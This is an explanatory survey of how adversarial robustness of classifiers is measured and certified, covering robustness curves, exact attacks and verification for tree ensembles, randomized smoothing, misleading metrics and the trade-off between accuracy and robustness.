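In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) tested whether defences against attackers who try to reconstruct the faces in a face-recognition network's training data make the network easier to fool. At the usual L∞ budget of about 8/255, or 0.031, AutoAttack reduced nearly every network's accuracy to 0%. The only exceptions scored 0.3% and 0.4%, which is three or four of the 1,024 test images.

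They repeated the test with smaller budgets. These are the results for one architecture on one dataset, with and without three of the privacy defences:

| Robust accuracy | ε = 0.00001 | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.0025 | ε = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.0% | 89.9% | 12.2% | 0% |
| BiDO | 92.3% | 84.7% | 12.1% | 0% |
| MID | 92.8% | 77.0% | 0.6% | 0% |
| TL-DMI | 86.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

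At a budget of 0.0005, the undefended network classifies nine in ten images correctly and the TL-DMI network classifies none correctly, although their scores at the usual budget are identical. At 0.00001, the attack is too weak to reveal much about robustness, and the scores are close to clean accuracy. The smaller budgets show which networks are more fragile, but none of these networks is safe against an attacker with the usual budget.

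The same tests include a clear case of hidden gradients. Another privacy defence, NegLS, disrupts the gradients that a reconstruction attack follows. With NegLS, the same architecture kept 78.2% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy at the usual budget, but 0% under the targeted version with the DLR loss.

### Robustness curves

Researchers can measure robust accuracy at many budgets and plot it against the budget ε. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) proposed plots of this kind. The curve starts at clean accuracy when ε is zero and cannot rise as ε grows, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does.

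When robust accuracy is plotted against the perturbation budget, the curves for two classifiers can cross. Suppose two classifiers both label every unaltered input correctly. With the first, half the inputs are very close to the decision boundary and half are far away. With the second, every input is a moderate distance from the boundary. At a small budget, the first has a robust accuracy of 50% and the second 100%. At a larger budget, the first still has 50%, but the second has fallen to 0%. A researcher who reports only one budget can therefore make either classifier look much better.

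In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) found crossings between real networks too, when they attacked small CIFAR-10 networks with PGD under L∞. The table shows their error rates converted to robust accuracy.

| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
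| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Adversarial training that also enlarges margins | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Training with a "robust loss" | 57% | 43% | 27% |

Adversarial training ranks first at a budget of 1/255 but below both other robust methods at 4/255 and 8/255. All three budgets are within the range researchers commonly use. Risse and colleagues surveyed 22 conference papers on robustness and found that 12 gave results for only one budget.

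Curves can also show that training fitted a network too closely to one budget. Risse and colleagues found that one MNIST network's curve changed slope at about the ε used in training. They suggest that training may have moved the decision boundary just far enough to pass the test at that budget.

A curve is still only as reliable as the attack used to produce it. In Torp and colleagues' tests on a second set of faces, an undefended network had 67.5% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.0005, compared with 54.2% for the MID network. At 0.0025 the order reversed, with 5.0% for the undefended network and 13.9% for MID. But at that larger budget, AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks left the undefended network with 5% to 7% accuracy and the MID network with 22% to 57%, depending on the attack. The wide range for MID suggests that the attacks were working poorly against it, and an adaptive attack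 might undo the reversal.

### Comparing an attack with random noise

A high attack success rate can mean that the attack found a particularly harmful direction, or that almost any perturbation of that size changes the model's answer. To distinguish the two, Nassiri and colleagues also added random noise to every feature in each row, drawn uniformly from between −ε and ε. They then subtracted the success rate of the noise from that of the attack.

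TabICL is a model that makes predictions by reading labelled example rows. On one dataset, the attack's success rate against TabICL was 35.1 percentage points higher than that of noise at a budget of 0.05, but only 0.6 points higher at 0.50. On the other dataset, at a budget of 0.50, the attack fooled XGBoost on 64.7% of rows and noise fooled it on 26.1%. Much of XGBoost's weakness there seems to depend on the direction of the change, whereas TabICL was fragile in general on the first dataset.

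The gap is also close to zero when neither the attack nor the noise works, so it has to be read together with the two rates. The noise changes each feature by ε/2 on average, while an L∞ attack tends to change many features by the full ε, so some of the attack's advantage could come from making larger changes. Noise that moved every feature by exactly ε, up or down at random, would be a stricter control.

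## Exact distances and guaranteed robustness

When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. One way to settle the matter is to calculate exactly how far an input has to move before its label changes. For a classifier c and an input x, the smallest evading distance is

r(x) = min ‖δ‖ subject to c(x + δ) ≠ c(x)

If the classifier labels x correctly, no perturbation smaller than r(x), the smallest evading distance, can fool it. Robust accuracy at a budget of ε is therefore the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which r(x) is greater than ε. The distances for all the test inputs give the whole robustness curve, of which a single robust accuracy score is one point.

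Papers usually reduce the list of distances to a mean or a median, which can hide large differences between inputs. Suppose two classifiers label the same ten inputs correctly. Classifier A has a distance of 0.02 on nine inputs and 0.82 on the tenth, while classifier B has a distance of 0.08 on all ten.

| | Mean distance | Median distance | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.05 | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.10 |
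|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 10% | 10% |
| Classifier B | 0.08 | 0.08 | 100% | 0% |

Classifier A has the higher mean because of one very robust input, although a perturbation of 0.05 is enough to fool it on the other nine. Means and medians also usually cover only inputs the classifier gets right, so they don't reflect clean accuracy. For example, a classifier that always gives the same answer has an infinite distance on every input.

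### An example by hand

A tree ensemble's thresholds divide the possible inputs into regions, and the score is constant within each region. Suppose an ensemble has three trees with one split each. The first votes +1 if x₁ > 0.50, the second if x₁ > 0.52 and the third if x₂ > 0.30. Each tree votes −1 otherwise. The input (0.53, 0.20) gets votes of +1, +1 and −1, so its score is +1 and its label is positive.

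| x₁ | x₂ | Score | L∞ distance from the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.52 | up to 0.30 | +1 | 0 (the input is here) |
| above 0.52 | above 0.30 | +3 | just over 0.10 |
| above 0.50, up to 0.52 | up to 0.30 | −1 | 0.01 |
| above 0.50, up to 0.52 | above 0.30 | +1 | just over 0.10 |
| up to 0.50 | up to 0.30 | −3 | 0.03 |
| up to 0.50 | above 0.30 | −1 | just over 0.10 |

The smallest evading distance is 0.01, the distance to the nearest region with a negative score. Lowering x₁ from 0.53 to 0.52 flips the second tree's vote and changes the score to −1. An attack that found only the negative region 0.03 away would make the ensemble look three times as robust as it is.

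A realistic ensemble has too many regions to check them all this way. One threshold for each of 784 pixels already produces 2⁷⁸⁴ regions.

### The exact solver for tree ensembles

Kantchelian and colleagues turned the search into a mixed-integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem in which the objective and constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers for such problems already existed. The program has these parts:

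- **Split variables.** Each split condition gets a variable that is 1 if the altered input satisfies it and 0 if not. In the example, p₁ stands for x₁ ≤ 0.50, p₂ for x₁ ≤ 0.52 and p₃ for x₂ ≤ 0.30.
- **Leaf variables.** Each leaf gets a variable that is 1 if the altered input reaches it and 0 otherwise.
- **Consistency constraints.** A number that is at most 0.50 is also at most 0.52, so p₁ ≤ p₂. The leaf variables of each tree must add up to 1, and the chosen leaf must agree with the splits on the path to it.
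- **The wrong-label constraint.** Multiplying each leaf variable by its leaf's value and adding up the results gives the new score, which must have the opposite sign. In the example, at least two trees must vote −1, so p₁ + p₂ + p₃ ≥ 2.
- **The objective.** The solver minimises the distance, written in terms of the split variables.

Under L1, the objective in the example is

minimise 0.02p₁ + 0.01p₂ + 0.10(1 − p₃)

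Crossing the threshold at 0.52 adds 0.01 to the distance, continuing to 0.50 adds another 0.02, and raising x₂ above 0.30 adds 0.10. The solution with the smallest distance is p₁ = 0, p₂ = 1 and p₃ = 1, at 0.01. For L∞, the program minimises one extra variable, which must be at least as large as the change to each feature.

Extra constraints can rule out impossible inputs. For example, if a table uses several yes-or-no columns to record one category, the program can require exactly one "yes" among them.

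A solver can take a very long time to prove that it has found the smallest distance. Kantchelian and colleagues used their solver in a benchmark of seven models, but it was still running after a day on a boosted-tree model hardened against attacks. For that model, they reported the best evading input found within an hour, so the true distances may be smaller than those reported.

### Why the problem is hard

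Other solvers face the same difficulty. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that finding an input with a positive score is NP-complete for tree ensembles. A proposed answer to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds answers quickly in every case. A fast method for one such problem would give a fast method for all of them.

Their proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. Given a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", the task is to find out whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Suppose there are 13 clauses. Each clause becomes a tree, and each variable becomes a feature that counts as true when it is above 0.5. A tree outputs +1 if its clause is true and −13 if it is false. If all the clauses are true, the outputs add up to a score of 13. If even one is false, the score is at most 12 − 13 = −1.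 An attacker who finds an input with a positive score has therefore solved the 3-SAT problem, whatever norm is used to measure the attack.

Some ensembles are still easy to analyse. With a single tree, a program can calculate the distance to every leaf with a different label. Ensembles of one-split trees, like the one in the example, are also easy under L∞. Each feature can move by up to ε regardless of the others, so the program can find the worst value for each feature separately and add up the effects.

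### How approximate attacks flatter a model

The distance to any input that fools a model is an upper limit on the smallest distance that would fool it, so a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, measured how much 100 images of handwritten 2s and 6s had to change to fool ordinary boosted trees. An approximate attack that sees only the model's labels found a mean L∞ distance of 0.168. The exact solver found a mean of 0.064, so the attack overstated the distance by a factor of 2.6.

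For a model trained with the robust tree method, the attack found a distance of 0.406 and the solver found 0.315. The attack overstated the ordinary model's distance much more, so it understated the benefit of robust training, showing a 2.4-fold improvement instead of 4.9-fold. Chen and colleagues describe the two methods' distances as comparable. That is roughly true on their smallest datasets (for example, 0.215 against 0.201 for breast cancer records), but not on the digits.

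Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, compared more attacks on the same task. These are mean L∞ distances for an ordinary and a robust model, calculated from between 500 and 1,990 test images:

| Method | Ordinary model | Robust model | Robust ÷ ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBA-Appr | 0.963 | 0.671 | 0.7 |
| SignOPT | 0.480 | 0.588 | 1.2 |
| HSJA | 0.277 | 0.470 | 1.7 |
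| Cube | 0.143 | 0.337 | 2.4 |
| LT-Attack | 0.097 | 0.333 | 3.4 |
| Exact solver | 0.065 | 0.313 | 4.8 |

The weakest attack, RBA-Appr, ranks the two models in the wrong order. It searches only regions that contain training examples, and on this task those regions are far from most test images.

LT-Attack is Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh's own method. It starts from an input that already fools the model and represents it by the leaf it reaches in each tree. At each step it usually changes the leaf in one tree, choosing the change that brings the input closest to the original while still fooling the model. LT-Attack took about 0.2 seconds per image on the ordinary model, compared with 29 seconds for the exact solver. On HIGGS, a physics dataset with 10.5 million training examples, the solver took 52 minutes per input and LT-Attack took 0.04 seconds, and their mean distances agreed to three decimal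 places. But LT-Attack's accuracy varies by dataset, and on MNIST with all ten digits its mean distance was about twice the exact one.

### Certified accuracy

Verification replaces the search for a successful attack with a proof that none exists. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier provably labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. It can never be higher than robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack can never be lower:

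certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

In the earlier example, the classifier was still right on 600 of 1,000 images under attack. If a verifier proves that 520 of those are safe and runs out of time on the other 80, robust accuracy is between 52% and 60%.

For a fixed ε, a tree verifier only has to determine whether an evading input exists within that distance, which is often quicker than finding the smallest distance. One such program, Veritas, searches a graph that connects leaves from different trees if the same input can reach them. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, 2024) speeds up both Veritas and the exact solver by reusing information from earlier searches. On the two datasets they examined most closely, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the evading inputs. Their program therefore searches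 the frequently changed features first, with all the others fixed. Any evading input it finds this way also fools the full ensemble, but if it finds none, it has to search all the features before it can declare the original input safe. The method was 7.7 times faster on average.

### Ensembles built for verification

Another solution is to train ensembles that are easy to verify. Verifying one tree is easy, but successful attacks on separate trees don't always combine into an attack on the ensemble. Suppose a feature has a value of 11, one tree gives the wrong answer if it falls to 10, and another gives the wrong answer if it rises above 12. An attacker who can change the feature by up to 2 can fool either tree but not both at once.

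Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, avoid such conflicts by requiring thresholds on the same feature in different trees to be more than 2ε apart. An attacker can move a feature by at most ε in either direction and so can cross that feature's thresholds in only one tree. Attacks on different trees then use different features and do not conflict. The three-tree example, with thresholds of 0.50 and 0.52 on x₁, meets this condition only for budgets below 0.01.

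To verify such an ensemble, a program finds the smallest attack on each tree, sorts these attacks by size and combines just enough of the smallest ones to change the majority vote. If their combined size is more than ε, no attack of size ε or less can change the prediction. For N nodes and m trees, the running time grows in proportion to N + m log m, so it doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the ensemble.

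Calzavara and colleagues built these ensembles from a random forest by picking the trees whose thresholds clash least and moving apart the thresholds that still clash. The table compares 101-tree ensembles under L∞ at the largest budget they tried for each dataset. In some cases the verifier for ordinary forests ran out of time, so the table gives a range.

| Dataset and budget | Ordinary: clean accuracy | Ordinary: robust accuracy | Verifiable: clean accuracy | Verifiable: robust accuracy |
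|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 2 and 6, ε = 0.015 | 99% | 62–72% | 99% | 94% |
| Malware, ε = 0.015 | 98% | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Web spam, ε = 0.0006 | 94% | 81% | 85% | 82% |

Verifying the digit model took 129 seconds in total. Verifying the ordinary forest took 22,220 seconds with a limit of two minutes per image, and still left 168 images undecided. On digits the verifiable ensemble is clearly better. On web spam it loses nine points of clean accuracy and gains one point of robust accuracy, so its main advantage there is fast verification.

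### Resilience

Even an exact robust accuracy applies only to the inputs in the test set. *Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a decision tree that is 90% accurate on two very similar test sets but has a robust accuracy of 70% on one and 40% on the other. The second figure is lower because more of that set's inputs happen to lie close enough to a threshold for the attacker to push them across it.

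They propose a stricter measure called resilience. A classifier is resilient on an input if it labels the input correctly under every allowed perturbation and its predictions are also stable under attack at every point in a small neighbourhood of the input. The neighbourhood represents other inputs that could have been in the test set instead.

To test whether this matters in practice, Calzavara and colleagues made 100 variants of each of four test sets by slightly moving the inputs. For an ordinary forest on breast cancer records, clean accuracy ranged from 94.1% to 95.6% and robust accuracy from 90.4% to 95.6%. Some individual trees were far more fragile. One tree that classified motor readings had 100% clean accuracy and 93.3% robust accuracy. Its resilience was at least 39.9% and can't be much higher, because among the variants they found successful attacks near 59.9% of the inputs.

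If the neighbourhood and the attack use the same norm, with radii of ν and ε, resilience is just robust accuracy at a budget of ε + ν, so it is less novel than it may seem. The two differ in these experiments because the attacker could change only one feature, while the neighbourhood allowed small changes to all of them. A robustness curve that drops steeply just beyond the chosen budget gives much the same warning. Neither measure replaces a larger test set. The breast cancer test set had only about 137 records, so chance alone could move its scores by several points.

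### Bounds for neural networks

Exact verification of neural networks is also NP-complete, so most methods calculate bounds instead. The simplest is interval bound propagation, which starts with the range of values that each input can take and calculates the range of each neuron's output, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score of the true class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the network classifies every input within those ranges correctly.

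The ranges are often too wide. Suppose an input a can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and two classes have scores of 2a + 0.1 and 2a. The first score is always higher by 0.1. But the method computes each score's range separately, getting 0.9 to 1.3 and 0.8 to 1.2. These overlap, so it can't certify the prediction. The ranges don't record that both scores depend on the same a.

An incomplete verifier can fail to certify a safe input. A complete verifier splits the range of possibilities into pieces and bounds each one, and with enough time it always reaches a definite answer. According to Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, difficult cases often remain infeasible to verify.

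Certified training makes networks easier to verify by including the bounds in the training loss. Interval bounds overestimate the worst possible loss, while adversarial training underestimates it because its attack may miss the worst perturbation. One leading method, MTL-IBP, uses a weighted average of the two losses. Another, SABR, calculates bounds for a smaller region around an adversarial input. Both let the user choose how much to emphasize certified accuracy, usually at the expense of clean accuracy.

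### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can certify networks that are too large for those methods. It turns any base classifier into a smoothed classifier, which returns the label that the base classifier gives most often when random Gaussian noise is added to the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this label cannot change within an L2 distance of

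R = (σ / 2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability of the most common label, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.90 and p_B = 0.05, the radius is 0.73.

The two-class proof considers the worst base classifier that is consistent with p_A. Its decision boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the attack. Moving the input by a distance d towards that boundary lowers the probability of the original label to

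Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ )

This stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). No method can prove a larger radius from these probabilities alone, because for some base classifiers the label changes just beyond σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Many papers use this two-class formula, σΦ⁻¹(p_A), even with more than two classes. It is simpler but gives a smaller radius, 0.64 in the example above. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the two-class formula also gives no certificate when p_A is one half or less. With p_A = 0.45, p_B = 0.20 and σ = 0.5, the full formula still certifies a radius of 0.18.

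Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so a program estimates it from many noisy copies of the input and uses a lower confidence limit. A common choice is 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence. Even if every copy gets the same label, the two-class formula gives a radius of at most about 3.8σ. Using more noise raises this maximum radius but makes images harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, with 67% clean accuracy, and 12% at a radius of 3.0, with 44% clean accuracy.

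### When average certified radius misleads

Many smoothing papers rank methods by average certified radius, which counts misclassified inputs as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) show in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a useless classifier can score arbitrarily well. With two equally common classes and σ = 1, a classifier that always gives the same answer is right on half the inputs, and noise never affects it. It can therefore score higher than a classifier that is right on every input with p_A = 0.9.

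| Noisy copies per input | Constant classifier | Useful classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice as the number of copies grows, and beyond 200 copies the constant classifier always ranks first. Its average radius keeps growing because more copies allow a higher lower bound on p_A, and the radius grows without limit as p_A approaches 1.

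For the same reason, easy inputs dominate the average. With σ = 1, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7 to the radius, about as much as raising p_A from 0 to 0.76. Sun and colleagues exploited this by discarding hard images during training and concentrating on easy ones. The table compares their method on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training on noisy images, both at σ = 0.5.

| | Average radius | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.5 |
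|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 9.4% |
| Training that favours easy images | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 29.0% |

The second method had the highest average radius of the seven compared, although it misclassifies nine more images in every hundred. The higher average reflects much better results at large radii, but it doesn't show which images do worse. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting certified accuracy at several radii, or the whole distribution of p_A.

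### Certified scores in 2026

*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports the highest recent CIFAR-10 scores among these works. Its classifier has 90.1% clean accuracy and certified accuracies of 84.5%, 78.2% and 40.5% at L2 budgets of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Its boundary error at 0.5 is therefore at most about 12%. The best method in Sun and colleagues' comparison certified 59.3% at that budget, but the newer classifier builds on a pretrained network, which probably explains some of the gain. On ImageNet, slower methods that use diffusion models to remove noise still have higher certified accuracy.

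*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 44.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75 and 32.7% on ImageNet at 1.5, and describes both as better than all its baselines. Sun and colleagues' tables already contain higher figures at those radii, 48.3% and 37.8%. The new method's advantage is its clean accuracy, which is 85.4% on CIFAR-10 and 72.3% on ImageNet, compared with 76.6% and 54.6% for the older methods.

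Progress in certified training under L∞ has been slower than published results suggest. Kaulen and colleagues tuned each method across the full range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy, where earlier papers had usually compared one setting per method. Many older methods had been poorly tuned, and better settings shrank the gains of recent years, especially at larger perturbation budgets. No method was best across the whole range. SABR generally did better at high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy.

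## The view that robustness costs accuracy

Certified training usually gains certified accuracy at the expense of clean accuracy, and adversarial training shows a similar pattern. Tsipras and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks of one architecture in three ways and attacked them with an L∞ budget of 8/255:

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered only | 92.20% | 0.00% |
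| Half unaltered, half attacked | 84.72% | 37.56% |
| Attacked only | 79.57% | 41.93% |

A poor training method could make robust classifiers less accurate, in which case a better method or more data might restore the accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues argue that the data itself can also cause this loss of accuracy, when the most predictive features are ones an attacker can easily change.

### One strong feature and 10,000 weak ones

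The argument uses a simple model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μy and standard deviation 1. Here, p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and μ is 0.03.

A single weak feature is nearly useless, because its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak features cancels most of the noise. The average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, and its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.

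Suppose an attacker has an L∞ budget of 0.06. The attacker lowers every weak feature by 0.06 if the label is +1 and raises every one by 0.06 if the label is −1. This moves the mean of each weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y, so the sign of their average matches the label only 0.13% of the time. The same budget can only move the strong feature from 1 to 0.94, which doesn't change its sign.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.06 |
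|---|---|---|
| Uses only the strong feature | 95% | 95% |
| Averages the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Bayes-optimal, using all the features | 99.95% | at most 0.6% |

The size of the budget matters a lot. With a budget of 0.01, the averaging classifier would still be right 97.7% of the time under attack, which is better than a classifier that uses the strong feature alone.

### Why every very accurate classifier fails

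Tsipras and colleagues prove that the problem affects every classifier in this model. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ and the budget is at least 2μ, then

robust accuracy ≤ δp / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the limit is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

The proof relies on attacked inputs that look like unaltered inputs of the other class. If an input has label +1 and its strong feature matches that label, the attack leaves the strong feature at +1 but makes the weak features follow the distribution for label −1. The features of an unaltered input with label −1 and a wrong strong feature have the same distribution. No classifier can tell these two kinds of input apart, so the more often it labels the unaltered kind correctly, the more often it mislabels the attacked kind.

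Out of 10,000 inputs, about 9,500 have a strong feature that is right and 500 have one that is wrong. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes at most 100 mistakes, so it is right on at least 400 of the 500, or 80%. It is therefore wrong on at least 80% of the 9,500 once the attacker alters them, which leaves at most 1,900 correct answers. If all 100 mistakes are among the 500, the classifier gets none of those 500 right under attack, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%.

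For the general proof, let a be the classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs whose strong feature is right, and b its error rate on those whose strong feature is wrong. Then

clean error = p·a + (1 − p)·b

accuracy under this attack = (1 − p)·a + p·b

Because p is at least one half, the second quantity is at most p/(1 − p) times the first, which gives the theorem.

More data does not overcome this limit, because the proof uses the distribution itself rather than a training set. The limit therefore applies even to someone who knows the distribution exactly. Tsipras and colleagues contrast this with a 2018 model by Schmidt and colleagues, in which robust learning needs far more examples than ordinary learning but unlimited data allows both high accuracy and high robustness. A more complex classifier doesn't overcome the limit either, because the proof is not restricted to linear classifiers,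 although Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) describe the result that way in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*.

The training method still determines the balance between a classifier's clean and robust accuracy. For a support vector machine (a standard linear classifier) and slightly stronger weak features, Tsipras and colleagues prove that ordinary training gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives 95% for both. Most people worried about attacks would happily accept the loss of clean accuracy in this model.

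### Fragile features in photographs

The wider claim is that real classifiers also rely on patterns that predict the label well but don't survive small perturbations. Tsipras and colleagues looked for such patterns in linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels whose correlation fell below a certain level. At least one of the accuracies they report for this experiment must be wrong, because the adversarially trained classifier scores 74.65% under attack but only 70.05% on unaltered test images.

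Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues formally define these patterns in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). A feature is any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Its usefulness is the average of y·f(x), which is positive if the feature tends to agree with the label y. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can make this average negative.

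In the model above, the scaled average of the weak features has a usefulness of 0.95, and the strong feature has a usefulness of 0.90. An attacker with a budget of 0.06 can reduce these to −0.95 and 0.84. Ordinary training depends only on the values without an attack, so it does not favor the strong feature.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether photographs contain useful non-robust features by changing the labels of a training set:

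1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Pick a new class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that shifts every class to another one, so that all dogs become "frogs", for example.
3. Perturb the image slightly so that the network assigns it to the new class, and label it with that class.
4. Train a second network on the perturbed images and new labels, then test it on unaltered images with their true labels.

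Almost all the new training labels look wrong to a person, but the second network learned to classify ordinary test images. Restricted ImageNet, in the table, is a set of ImageNet photographs grouped into a few broad classes such as "dog" and "bird".

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
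| Perturbed images, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The shifted labels provide the stronger evidence, because a network that learned from the visible content of those images would consistently give the wrong answer. It would call unaltered dogs "frogs", for example, and score close to zero. The actual network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned from the perturbations.

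Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a weakness in the random-label version. An attack that pushes an image towards "frog" may also add faint traces of robust features. A linear classifier that could use only ten robust features scored 23.5% on CIFAR-10 after training on the random labels. After training on the shifted labels it scored 6.8%, which is below chance, so this kind of leak doesn't explain the shifted-label result.

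The main reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), presents perturbations that fool one network but contain nothing another network can learn from. The attack pushes an image towards the wrong class for the target network while keeping ten other networks on the right class. It fooled the target on 98.6% of images, but only 0.8% of the perturbed images fooled a newly trained network in the same way, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. In a repeat of the shifted-label experiment, a network trained on these images reached 2.5% accuracy on the true labels, compared with 23.7% for one trained on PGD images. Some adversarial perturbations are therefore specific to one network and unrelated to useful features.

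Nakkiran also trained a fragile classifier on a dataset that has no fragile features. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when a large network was trained until it memorised the wrong labels, its prediction changed on almost every test image when each pixel moved by 0.01. Stopping the training early produced a robust network.

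In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that such "bugs" exist. They say they claimed only that many adversarial perturbations use real features, not that all do, so removing the bugs would not remove the vulnerability. This answer is fair, and the shifted-label result supports it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a rival explanation, based on networks representing more features than they have neurons.

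The relabelling experiment shows that fragile features are enough for moderate accuracy, but not that a classifier needs them for high accuracy, because a photograph may also contain robust features that carry the same information. Ilyas and colleagues themselves describe a similar setting in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training produces an accurate, fragile one.

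### TRADES: choosing a point on the trade-off

If accuracy and robustness conflict, a training method should let the user choose between them. TRADES, the method that Zhang and colleagues based on splitting robust error into clean error and boundary error, does this with a single weight. It minimises

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the network's output for the unaltered input and f(x′) its output for the altered one. The first term is the ordinary loss, which rewards correct labels on unaltered inputs. The second penalises changes in the output under attack, whether or not the original output was correct. Adversarial training instead compares the output for the altered input directly with the true label.

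At each step, the program uses PGD to search for the x′ that changes the output most. The search starts very slightly away from x, because at x the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero. The program then adjusts the network to reduce both terms.

The weight 1/λ sets the penalty for a change in output. In the example with alternating stripes, a weight near zero gives the Bayes-optimal classifier, and a very large weight gives the one that always predicts "positive".

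Zhang and colleagues varied the weight on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 0.031 and a 20-step PGD attack:

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.78% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.33% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 37.00% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 32.65% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.08% |

Raising the weight on robustness improves robust accuracy much more when the weight is low. Going from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2 points, while going from 4 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 points and raises robust accuracy by only 0.4. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, going from 0.1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 0.25 points and raises robust accuracy by 4.6 points. Zhang and colleagues think this is probably because MNIST is easier.

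These figures show what one method can do with one network and one training set, not the limit of what is possible. At almost the same budget, the 2024 network at the top of RobustBench scores higher than every row of the table on both measures.

### Later theorems and what they assume

The model of Tsipras and colleagues has a very particular structure, and other researchers have since looked for trade-offs in broader settings.

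Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *A Fundamental Performance Limitation for Adversarial Classification*, consider two classes whose inputs are single numbers from known, smooth distributions. They measure how quickly accuracy changes when an attacker shifts a parameter of the distributions, such as a mean, rather than using a budget ε. Under two technical conditions, some small move of the most accurate classifier's boundary makes it less sensitive to such shifts but usually less accurate. Because accuracy is at its peak at the original boundary, a very small move barely changes it, while sensitivity falls in proportion to the move.

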